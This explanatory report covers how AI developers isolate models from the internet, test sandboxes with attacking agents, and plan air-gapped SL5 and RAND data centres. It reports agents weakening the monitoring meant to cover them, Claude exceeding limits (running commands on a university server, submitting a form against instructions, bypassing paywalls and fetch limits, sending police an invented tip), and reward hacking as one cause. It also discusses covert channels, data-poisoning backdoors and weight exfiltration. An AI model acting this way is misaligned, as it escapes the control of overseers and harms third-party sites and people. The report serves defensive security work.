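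The timings suggest that OpenAI noticed its agents' misbehaviour quickly but took far too long to act, whereas Clubic concludes that the company has half admitted to noticing too slowly. An automatic stop might have fixed the delay, although it would also have interrupted training for every false alarm.

Another weakness of monitoring appeared in early October. Two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming work inside the company weakened the monitoring meant to cover them. OpenAI found that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them. These agents were in internal use, not in training, but the same could presumably happen wherever a model can edit the software that monitors it.

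Still, in September the monitors caught what the isolation had failed to prevent. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of frontier models with tools. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when there is least evidence that a model is aligned, and more on alignment and product controls as the model gains wider access after training.

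### Testing the boundaries continuously

OpenAI tests its isolation by attacking it, a practice known as red-teaming. Teams of agents powered by the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be kept separate from. OpenAI runs these tests continuously and has set aside substantial computing power for them.

OpenAI tested whether its outer perimeter could hold on its own. It built a replica of its training environment and gave the attacking agents full control of a server from the start, as if they had already broken out of the sandbox and evaded the monitors. It also gave them source code, configuration files and documents about known vulnerabilities. Skipping the inner barriers is a sensible way to test layered defences, because in an ordinary test a strong inner barrier can hide a weak outer one.

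The agents did find flaws, which OpenAI says it has used to strengthen its defences. It reports that they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, which the next model may be able to use. It also does not rule out a route that the monitors can detect, which is safe only if staff act on the alert, and that took them hours in September.

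Testing with its own models also gives a developer limited evidence. If today's strongest model fails to escape, that is good evidence about models of similar ability but weaker evidence about the one now in training, which may be better at hacking. Continuous testing reduces this problem, since OpenAI can use each new model to attack the environment in which it will train the next.

Clubic reports that OpenAI now requires this testing, in the form of a simulated attack, before every frontier training run. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Aviation and nuclear power use such documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL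 run. It conceded that AI safety cases cannot yet be as rigorous as those in older industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### When the internet might come back

OpenAI says it trains its models offline because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring, and the security of the internet's infrastructure. It will keep them offline in training until improvements "justify broader internet access". Engadget noted that the company did not explain what those improvements would look like.

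OpenAI has partial control over two of these conditions, since it can work on alignment and build monitors that stop a model in minutes. The third depends on the owners of the millions of websites that a model with live access can reach. Many of these sites are old and badly maintained, and OpenAI cannot fix them. If capable models keep getting better at finding flaws faster than site owners repair them, the case for live access during training would weaken, even if OpenAI's own safeguards improved.

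The policy was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI repeated that it considered training without live access the responsible approach. OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Anthropic's three reports

Anthropic published reports on cybersecurity incidents involving its models on 30 July and 9 September. The first dealt with incidents during tests of hacking ability, and the second assessed what such incidents implied about the models' alignment. Anthropic then widened its search to other evaluations and to its staff's own use of its Claude models. On 9 October it published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the new cases into four kinds:

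- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for it.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* gives examples. One model hit an error while using a university's online tool for scientific analysis and ended up running commands on the university's server. Another submitted a form despite instructions to stop just before submitting it. A third sent the police a tip containing invented information, but the tip went no further because it landed in spam.

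Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the ones in its two earlier reports. It found minimal real-world impact, and to its knowledge the cases did not involve customer data or its own internal systems. But some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. According to IANS, the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

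The minor cases are in one respect more troubling than the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability with their guardrails off, so it is not very surprising that they hacked something. But the model at the university was trying to do a scientific analysis. If models take such shortcuts during ordinary work, isolating the hacking tests won't solve a developer's problem.

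Anthropic found one likely cause in its own training, where some environments had rewarded models for working around the restrictions on their tools. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. Anthropic is removing or repairing these environments and extending its alignment training, which had focused on programming, to web search and computer use.

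A model can learn to get around restrictions in a simulated environment just as well as on the live web, if the simulation rewards it for doing so. Cutting the connection protects outsiders during training, but does not by itself prevent the model from learning such habits and keeping them after release.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Clubic reports that the restriction covers all of them. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and gave up others. It will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

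Anthropic has also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In tests, the new tools blocked every case the company had reported. That is a minimum requirement more than a strong result, because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools. Blocking kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet is harder, and Anthropic's decision to keep evaluations offline suggests that it isn't confident the tools can do that.

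In August, Anthropic had expressed more trust in its guardrails. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the August statement was about a pause in training and the October measure is about tests. But Anthropic now accepts that alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions, and that it also needs restricted access and constant monitoring.

### How far the two measures go

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
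|---|---|---|
| Date of announcement | 23 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| Work without live access | frontier model training | all internal evaluations |
| Replacement | stored web pages and offline applications | offline versions of some evaluations |
| Condition for restoring access | better alignment, monitoring and internet security | proof that safeguards and monitoring are reliable |

The two companies restricted live internet access most at different stages. OpenAI removed it from training, where stored pages are a workable substitute. It was more cautious about removing access from testing and left room for exceptions. Anthropic removed live access from internal evaluations, where it is harder to replace, so it may learn less about its models before release. It also loses some comparisons with other companies' models when it gives up a public evaluation.

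For training, Anthropic announced a repair of faulty environments and a review of transcripts. This is a smaller step than OpenAI's offline world, which is probably more expensive. However, Anthropic acted across all its internal evaluations after incidents it considered minor, while OpenAI acted after a serious incident and a repeat.

Neither measure covers everything that went wrong. Some of Anthropic's cases came from internal use of Claude, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were also doing internal work. Employees often need a model that can reach real systems for such work, so the companies depend more on alignment, monitoring and limits on the tools. They also depend more on these safeguards for customers' agents, which still browse the live web.

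### Isolated models on connected machines

OpenAI intends its models to have no internet access during frontier training, and Anthropic intends the same for models in its internal evaluations. In September, however, models in OpenAI's frontier training could briefly reach the internet.

OpenAI's researchers work with the machines remotely, so an outsider who can pass as a researcher can get in over a network. Anthropic's restriction limits which websites Claude can contact during a test but doesn't change who can log in to the computers that run Claude.

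Cloud providers still operate most of the hardware for both companies. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and part of its outer perimeter consists of the cloud's own rules about connections and permissions. Neither company had to leave its provider or buy servers to cut its models off, which made the change much quicker than a move to new buildings would have been. However, the barrier therefore depends on the provider's software working properly and the developer configuring it correctly.

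Both arrangements are therefore network isolation, not an air gap. OpenAI's measurements, logs and logins still cross the boundary automatically. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that real physical separation would require research teams to more or less move into the data centres.

The measures are also meant to restrict the models' own actions, not to stop thieves. The blocked perimeter may make the weights harder to steal too, but an intruder with a stolen employee login may be able to use connections that are closed to the models. The cut-off would make little difference to a spy working for the cloud provider.

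## The SL5 standard: a design for an air-gapped AI developer

A developer that wanted to keep out foreign spies would have to change much more than OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of the SL5 standard, which describes what such a developer would need to build. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024.

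### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) introduced the security levels in a report on protecting model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover. They also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each level is the protection needed to stop one of these classes.

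| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | organised criminals and insiders | few copies of the weights, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | routine operations by leading state hackers | hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100 |
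| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, armed guards |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At SL5, RAND wants the weights either on an isolated network or inside a tamperproof device that can run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI in 2024. Nobody may work on the system alone, and staff may not break a security rule even to repair a service that is down. RAND also wants eight independent layers of defence, each meant to hold even if the other seven fail.

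In 2024 RAND thought SL5 could not yet be achieved and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. The SL5 list is therefore a compromise among experts, and it has not been publicly tested against the attackers it is supposed to stop.

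The leading developers are still far from SL5. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic had already conceded in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

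Progress seems to have been slow. Thiergart estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3. That was an informal guess and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the leading companies gained at most one level in about a year and a half. Even SL3 takes a lot of work. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it into 262 controls, which RAND thinks a developer could put in place within six to twelve months.

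### The draft and the attacker it assumes

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, is a non-profit project that began in March 2025. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology. By March 2026 about 100 people were working on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and people from data centre companies. A separate group of executives advised them.

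The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and the security chief of Fluidstack, one of the companies that operate Anthropic's dedicated sites. They took part as individuals and do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft is not binding, but people who would have to carry it out helped to shape it.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker about as strong as attackers get. They describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation can also use infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades.

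The SL5 standard assumes a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. It argues that, at that point, the developer earns more by using its model for research inside the company than by serving customers. This assumption makes the whole design much easier, because a model used for internal research can run on a closed network.

Besides the weights, the design is meant to protect research secrets, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the text that comes out (which a rival could use to train an imitation). Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but leave measures specific to it for a later version. Many of the barriers should work against both spies and misaligned models. Thiergart thinks that nothing can contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely. Strong containment could still allow time to find better solutions.

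The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chips and a programme for vetting staff. It adds to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new.

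A later web copy of the standard lists an update on 4 June 2026 but is still labelled version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). No second version appears to have been published.

The schedule may be too slow. The SL5 Task Force considers it likely that, on the current path, automated AI research will arrive before SL5 does. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive in January 2026 that AI might build its own successor within a year or two.

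### From the staging area to the weights

Outside data enters through a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Automated detectors there screen it for anything that could harm a model, such as planted text in training data or prompts that get a model to break its rules. Clean data moves on, suspicious data goes into quarantine, and data that fails the screening is rejected. The screening covers everything a model might read, including code, audio and configuration files.

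People could not check all of this by hand. The ten terabytes rumoured for GPT-4 would be about 1.7 trillion words if they were all text. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 55,000 years to read them. The detailed rules therefore require human review only when the detectors raise an alarm or cannot decide. Reviewers may look at a sample if there is too much quarantined data.

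The company's researchers work on the SL5 Network, which is behind the staging area. It has no connection to outside networks and contains nothing that the public can reach. It can span several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and data centres elsewhere. Steven Adler expected a real air gap to force research teams into the data centres, and Thiergart says frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert. Linking an office to distant data centres lets researchers stay in the office, but an outsider may be able to tap the link.

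The most valuable models are kept in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated networks within the SL5 Network. These enclaves are for systems that need direct access to the weights, including any system that trains or runs the model. Each enclave must fit in one physical facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

Suppose a model in an enclave is doing AI research. It writes a plan for an experiment, and the text of the plan crosses into the wider network. A machine there runs the experiment in a confined environment with few privileges, and the results go back to the model. The experimental code never runs next to the weights, so the company can run it without a full human review.

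The rules for code are much stricter inside an enclave. A program may run only if the company has tested it and signed it cryptographically, and the AI chips check the signature. RAND illustrates the risk with a harmless-looking function that returns a single weight, which can return all of them if someone calls it often enough.

The signed-code rule will probably annoy researchers more than any other part of the design. Someone who studies how a model works internally usually tries a line of code, looks at the result and tries another. Thiergart and colleagues ban this kind of interactive coding inside the enclaves, so the code for each new idea has to be tested and signed before it runs. RAND was less strict at SL3, suggesting that engineers be allowed to run any code on the weights in an isolated room, provided that no electronic device entered or left.

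All the network's equipment, including the researchers' terminals, must be in what the draft calls Red Zones. These follow the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

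Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the rooms also need shielding. Racks that hold the most valuable models need their own shielding, strong enough to cut a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. This is partly because an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message. A way of passing information through something not meant for communication is called a covert channel.

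Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and everyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort. Two people must also approve operations on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone.

All traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row. The devices must come from different manufacturers, so a spy who finds a flaw in one company's device still has to get through the other's. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this the "Rule of Two". Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves a Red Zone also needs a physically protected cable route, even though it is encrypted.

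### A deliberately slow connection

The design limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. This limit depends less on trusting people or software than any other part of the design, because hardware enforces it, for example with a cable that cannot carry data any faster. It still works if a thief has a valid login and nobody notices the theft. Data can enter much faster, so the limit does not slow the loading of training data.

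Thiergart and colleagues do not set a number, because the right number depends on the model's size. The illustrative figures below are for a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

| Illustrative quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1 trillion × 8 bits | 8 trillion bits |
| Time to copy them at 10 gigabits per second | 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion | 800 seconds, about 13 minutes |
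| Speed at which copying takes a year | 8 trillion ÷ 31.5 million seconds | about 250 kilobits per second |
| Text that fits through at that speed | 250,000 ÷ 32 bits per token | about 8,000 tokens per second |
| Time to send 2 terabytes at that speed | 16 trillion ÷ 250,000 | 64 million seconds, about two years |

The limit works because model weights are far larger than text. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. In six weeks, a thief who took over the entire 250-kilobit-per-second connection would get about 11% of this model. The stolen data would only have reached the wider SL5 Network, and the thief would still have to get it out of the building.

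A real limit should be much lower, because a thief does not need a perfect copy. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only four bits of each weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. Some models also consist of many partly separate components, and a quarter of their weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore recommends treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) supports this margin, because compression reduces how much data a thief has to move.

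With a tenfold margin, the limit for this model falls to 25 kilobits per second, or about 800 tokens per second. RAND's figure for SL4 is stricter, allowing outgoing data equal to 5% of the weights' size per year, or about 400 tokens per second for this model. RAND acknowledges that setting the threshold properly needs more research.

For SL5, RAND also caps everything that leaves the isolated network, including drives and paper, at 50 gigabytes a month. That is surprisingly high for a model of this size, because the whole model could leave in 20 months. The cap makes sense only together with RAND's other rules, which keep the SL4 limit in place and require several people to approve each transfer.

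Thieves could also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the outputs for this, to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Such a check would complement a speed limit on outgoing data, which restricts how much leaves but doesn't examine what it contains.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The answer may depend largely on who uses the model. If 2,000 researchers shared 8,000 tokens per second, each could receive about 260,000 words a day, far more than anyone can read. Even with the tenfold margin, each would get about 26,000.

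A service that sent 1,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million people would need about 1.2 million tokens per second, roughly 150 times the one-year limit. Pictures and video take more bandwidth than text, and one high-definition video stream at 5 megabits per second needs 20 times the limit. The draft's network does not serve the public. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer at SL5 could keep running models for users or would have to close everything. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since proposed separate sealed sites for serving users.

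Automated researchers could use up the allowance faster than human ones, because thousands of them may be sending out code and plans at once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The enclave could send only the model's answer, without its intermediate reasoning. It could also send a short experiment plan and have a weaker model outside write the code.

Training one model across several sites would slow down the most. Each site calculates proposed changes to the model's weights, called gradients, and the sites then have to combine them. At two bytes each, a trillion gradients come to 2 terabytes. A single exchange would take about two years at 250 kilobits per second, and training normally needs a great many exchanges.

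A courier who delivers 2 terabytes on drives the next day achieves about 185 megabits per second, some 740 times the connection's limit. The draft requires encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the connection. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could do RL training together by exchanging gradients once a day, but it is not known whether a model would learn well on that schedule. If sites can't train together, the developer has to train at one site, which needs enough chips and electricity for the entire run.

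The limit does little to protect small secrets. As Thiergart points out, an important research idea may be only a few lines of code, and stealing it could speed up a rival's work. Such a file would get through any usable connection in an instant, or someone could memorize it and take it out. Many of these ideas will be in the wider network anyway, because researchers work there. Protecting these ideas depends mainly on the air gap and the staff.

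### Staff whom a company cannot fully vet

RAND estimated that a top-priority state operation has a better than 80% chance of bribing or extorting someone at an average technology company, or of placing its own candidate there. That estimate is for a company with only basic security, so the odds at an SL5 developer should be lower. But shielding a room gives little protection against spies who can recruit someone who works in it.

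Thiergart and colleagues sort all jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It rescreens people in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months and monitors their work closely.

A private company can consult only sources the law allows, and these presumably don't include an intelligence agency's files. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues also don't yet know how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard, which is a serious gap in an industry that hires worldwide.

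Government clearances would give AI companies better information, but Thiergart considers the process too slow for them and notes that many of their technical staff are not US citizens. The draft mentions classified contracts, information sharing and new laws as possible ways for the government to help. According to Free Press Journal, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences, also wants more government involvement. She argues that the companies would benefit from classified assessments of the threats they face.

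The two-person rule partly makes up for weak vetting, because a spy then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. It works better if the company keeps changing the pairs. Giving fewer people access also helps, but RAND's experts disagreed on how far to go. Some insisted on a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

The draft also lets the company's own security chief certify its secure rooms, and leaves open whether that gives any meaningful assurance without a government inspector. Staff vetting looks like the open problem a developer is least able to solve alone, because it can't buy access to government records.

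### Poisoned data that passes the screening

The staging area has a more technical weakness, since nobody yet knows how to reliably detect well-made poisoned data. An attacker could use ordinary-looking text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. Thiergart and colleagues still require screening and tell developers to invest in research on better detectors, but they are not sure that the necessary breakthroughs will come.

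The air gap keeps a backdoored model from contacting the attacker, and the slow connection makes it hard to send out the model's weights. But the attacker may still be able to send triggers in through the new papers, code and data that the developer keeps importing.

An air gap helps much less against sabotage than against theft, because sabotage does not need an outgoing connection. A poisoned model that does AI research could make subtle mistakes in its experiments for months. Thiergart expects countries to have stronger reasons to sabotage each other's AI projects as they approach automated research, even if they no longer need to steal each other's models.

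Combined attacks are a particular concern. An attacker could hide malicious code in a software package and plant data that teaches the company's AI code reviewer to overlook it. If the company then signed the code, the chips in the Weight Enclave would accept it, because a signature proves only that somebody approved the code. Human reviewers could catch what the AI missed, but they will be tempted to rely on the AI as the amount of code grows.

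The developer has to record which version of the detector screened each piece of data so that it can rescan old data when detectors improve. Rescanning could reveal an attack years later, but it would not remove the poison from a model already trained on the data, and the developer might have to retrain that model.

### Encrypted links between sites

Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The Rule of Two protects against mistakes by one manufacturer, such as faulty firmware or poor handling of keys. It requires the two devices to come from different manufacturers, but they can still use the same encryption method, in which case anyone who breaks that method defeats both.

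This possibility became less theoretical on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods now used on the internet. A better-built device would not fix such weaknesses. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

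Without the names of the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether the devices in an SL5 network would be affected. The recommended remedy is to move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses. These standards replace the methods that two machines use to agree on a secret key or to sign a message, but not the ciphers that encrypt the data itself. The weaknesses are therefore probably in key agreement, signatures or both, though the statement does not confirm this.

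Earlier results support the same conclusion, but only weakly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. The attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, and it did not affect any system in use.

If key agreement is the weak point, a developer has two fairly simple defences. It can buy encryption devices that use the post-quantum standards, or have couriers carry secret keys between its sites so that the devices never have to agree on keys over the link. Keys are small, so one drive can hold a very large supply. Using a different mathematical method in each of the two devices would also restore much of the protection the Rule of Two is supposed to give.

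Traffic that has already crossed a link is harder to protect. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A spy who taps a developer's link today could store its encrypted research notes and code until they can be decrypted. The weights are safer, because two enclaves are not allowed to exchange them over a network and the slow connection restricts what else gets out. AI secrets also lose value faster than diplomatic ones, so a developer would suffer less if decryption took the spy ten years, but two years might still be too short.

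A weakness in signatures would also affect the enclaves. The draft's AI chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and they check the signature with keys built into the hardware. If an attacker could forge those signatures, the developer might have to replace the chips because it could not simply update the keys. The attacker would still have to get the forged firmware across the air gap, but a state with an insider or access to the supply chain might be able to do that.

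The announcement shows that an encryption method can look sound for years and then fail, which is a good reason not to use encrypted links for anything that must stay secret for long. Long-distance links may still be safe, because encryption that avoids the weaknesses already exists. A developer could avoid the problem by putting its researchers and machines on one site with no links to other sites. That would also come closer to an air gap in Shirey's strict sense, but the engineers would have to agree to move there.

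## RAND's isolated data centre for running trained models

The SL5 draft is so demanding mainly because people have to develop AI inside the network it describes. In August 2026 RAND proposed something much narrower, a secure data centre used only for inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer.

RAND designed the site to meet Security Level 5 and thinks developers could build one today with proven technologies. In 2024, it thought nobody could reach this level yet. Much of the change is probably due to the narrower task, since this site only runs trained models and the 2024 assessment also covered training and research. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so "proven" refers to the components rather than a complete site.

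### Leaving features out

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes an AI data centre designed to withstand a hostile state. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps the data centre has to carry out, and then cut every step and feature it could do without. The result is a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking, very few staff and restrictions on what people may bring in. Users must tolerate delays and interruptions. These choices closely resemble the August proposal.

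Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside". RAND takes this more common approach in its plan for SL3, which uses controls to address 31 kinds of attack. Controls are quicker to introduce because a developer can keep its existing machines. But each control has to keep working, whereas an attacker can't exploit a feature that the site doesn't have.

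RAND's August proposal seems less strict about networking, because it uses data diodes, which fall short of a strict air gap.

### One request, step by step

RAND's design combines strict partitions within the system, data diodes, and formally verified protocols for communication between the partitions. Formally verifying a protocol means proving mathematically that it meets a written specification for every possible input. The path below shows how these parts could work together, though a real site might arrange them differently.

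1. An analyst types a question at a terminal outside the site. Software there converts it to a simple format, such as plain text with a maximum length.
2. The question passes through a data diode that points inward. An attacker who takes over the machines behind it therefore can't use this link to send out the weights, though a harmful question can still get in.
3. A small program in the outermost partition checks the format and rejects anything that doesn't match. If engineers have verified this program, they know that no input, however strange, can make it break its rules.
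4. The question reaches the innermost partition, which holds the weights and runs the model. The protocol lets this partition receive questions and return answers. It includes no message for requesting the weights.
5. The answer passes a similar check and leaves through a diode that points outward. Nobody outside can use this link to send in commands.

The guarantee is weakest when answers leave the data centre, because they have to carry information. An answer could have pieces of the weights hidden in it and still have the right format. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that even without tampering, every answer reveals a little about the weights that produced it. Researchers have extracted one component of some OpenAI models using only ordinary customer access. Experts disagree widely about how far such attacks could go.

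A cap on outgoing data would therefore still be useful, and a site with few users could manage with a low one. If 500 analysts each asked 50 questions a day and each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the site would send out 25 million tokens a day, or about 290 per second. That is a little over a third of the stricter limit worked out above for a trillion-weight model. The analysts would ask more questions at some times of day than at others, but the answers could wait in a queue if the analysts can tolerate delays.

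### Why a small system can be verified

Formal methods use proofs that cover all of a program's possible inputs, rather than only the ones tried in ordinary testing. For this reason, the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the "gold standard" for systems that need high assurance.

The drawback is that verifying even a modest program often takes experts years, according to Galois' *High Voltage*. Galois, a company that specialises in this work, is collaborating with Math, Inc. to see whether AI can reduce the time to days or weeks. They are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up encrypted connections for WireGuard, a widely used networking tool. The RAND centre that proposed the inference site also conceived and funded this project.

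The programs that check messages at an inference site could be similarly short. If the software is fixed, engineers can verify it once and the proof stays valid. A research cluster runs far more code, and its researchers change some of it every day. AI could make the proofs much easier to produce, but somebody would still have to specify what each program should do, which a researcher trying out a new idea often doesn't know yet. The developer could still verify the parts of a cluster that rarely change, such as the programs at its boundary.

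A proof also covers only what is in the specification. A proof that a protocol never releases the weights does not show that the model gives good advice or that nobody planted a backdoor in it. It does not rule out leaks through radio signals from the hardware either, unless the specification includes them.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what work would do most for AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, just behind a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights. Several of those who ran the exercise work at RAND. The ranking suggests that much work on verification remains, so RAND's confidence that developers could build the site today looks a bit optimistic.

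### Running a model and developing one

| | Running a finished model | Developing a model |
|---|---|---|
| What has to enter | questions, and occasionally a new model | training data, software packages, research papers, new code |
| What has to leave | answers | the finished model, if it is to run elsewhere |
| Software | can stay fixed | changes constantly |
| People | a few on site | many researchers who work closely with the system |
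| Links between sites | not needed if the model fits in one site | may be needed for training and for remote offices |

Poisoned data is also less dangerous at an inference site. A malicious question can mislead the model while it answers, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

Developers also have less existing guidance for securing training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. Systems built around AI chips lack some of the points where a security team would normally inspect activity.

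However, a sealed inference site can't protect a model before it arrives. If the developer trained the model on a poorly protected network, a spy can steal the weights from that network. A developer at SL3 would therefore gain little protection by putting a second copy of its weights in an SL5 building.

RAND wants the site to keep users' questions and the model's answers secret, as well as the weights. An intelligence agency's questions might reveal which people it is watching, so the agency could benefit from a sealed site even if a rival already had the model.

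### What RAND gives up

RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and acknowledges that these make the site unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

A model at such a site could not search the live web. The operators would also have to bring in every new model under the rules for physical access, and frontier models go out of date within months. If someone discovers a flaw in fixed software, the operators can't install a repair straight away and may have to verify the repaired program first.

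Emergency response is a slightly surprising recommendation. If the site ran only intermittently, as Comer and Young propose for theirs, a rescue service could use it to prepare plans but could hardly depend on it during a flood. RAND might intend the site to be more available to such users, but that would mean giving up one of the simplifications that make it easier to secure.

### Research methods are harder to isolate

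IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a file of several terabytes is too large to memorise or read out over the phone, but a research idea can be short enough for both.

In July 2026, two weeks before RAND published its design for the inference site, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a RAND report on what they call algorithmic insights. These are techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. The report divides them into three categories:

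- **Training insights** improve a model before or during its main training. Examples include better ways to clean data and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model afterwards, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- **Inference insights** make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. For example, a developer can store the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory.

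A sealed inference site could protect code that contains inference insights, but the engineers who wrote the code would still know how it works. Training and post-training insights are part of development, which is harder to isolate.

About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief who steals weights gets one model that works immediately. Stolen methods could improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

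The most valuable methods are not necessarily the hardest to steal. Experts who took part in the study thought the transformer's central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code would be much harder to pass on this way.

### How insights leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them taken from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six they added include hidden microphones, reading over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation. The experts considered spying through people the most serious threat.

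Air-gapping every computer in a building would not stop a microphone hidden in a meeting room from picking up a discussion of a new training method. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which Soviet agents could power with radio waves from outside. American intelligence didn't find it until 1952.

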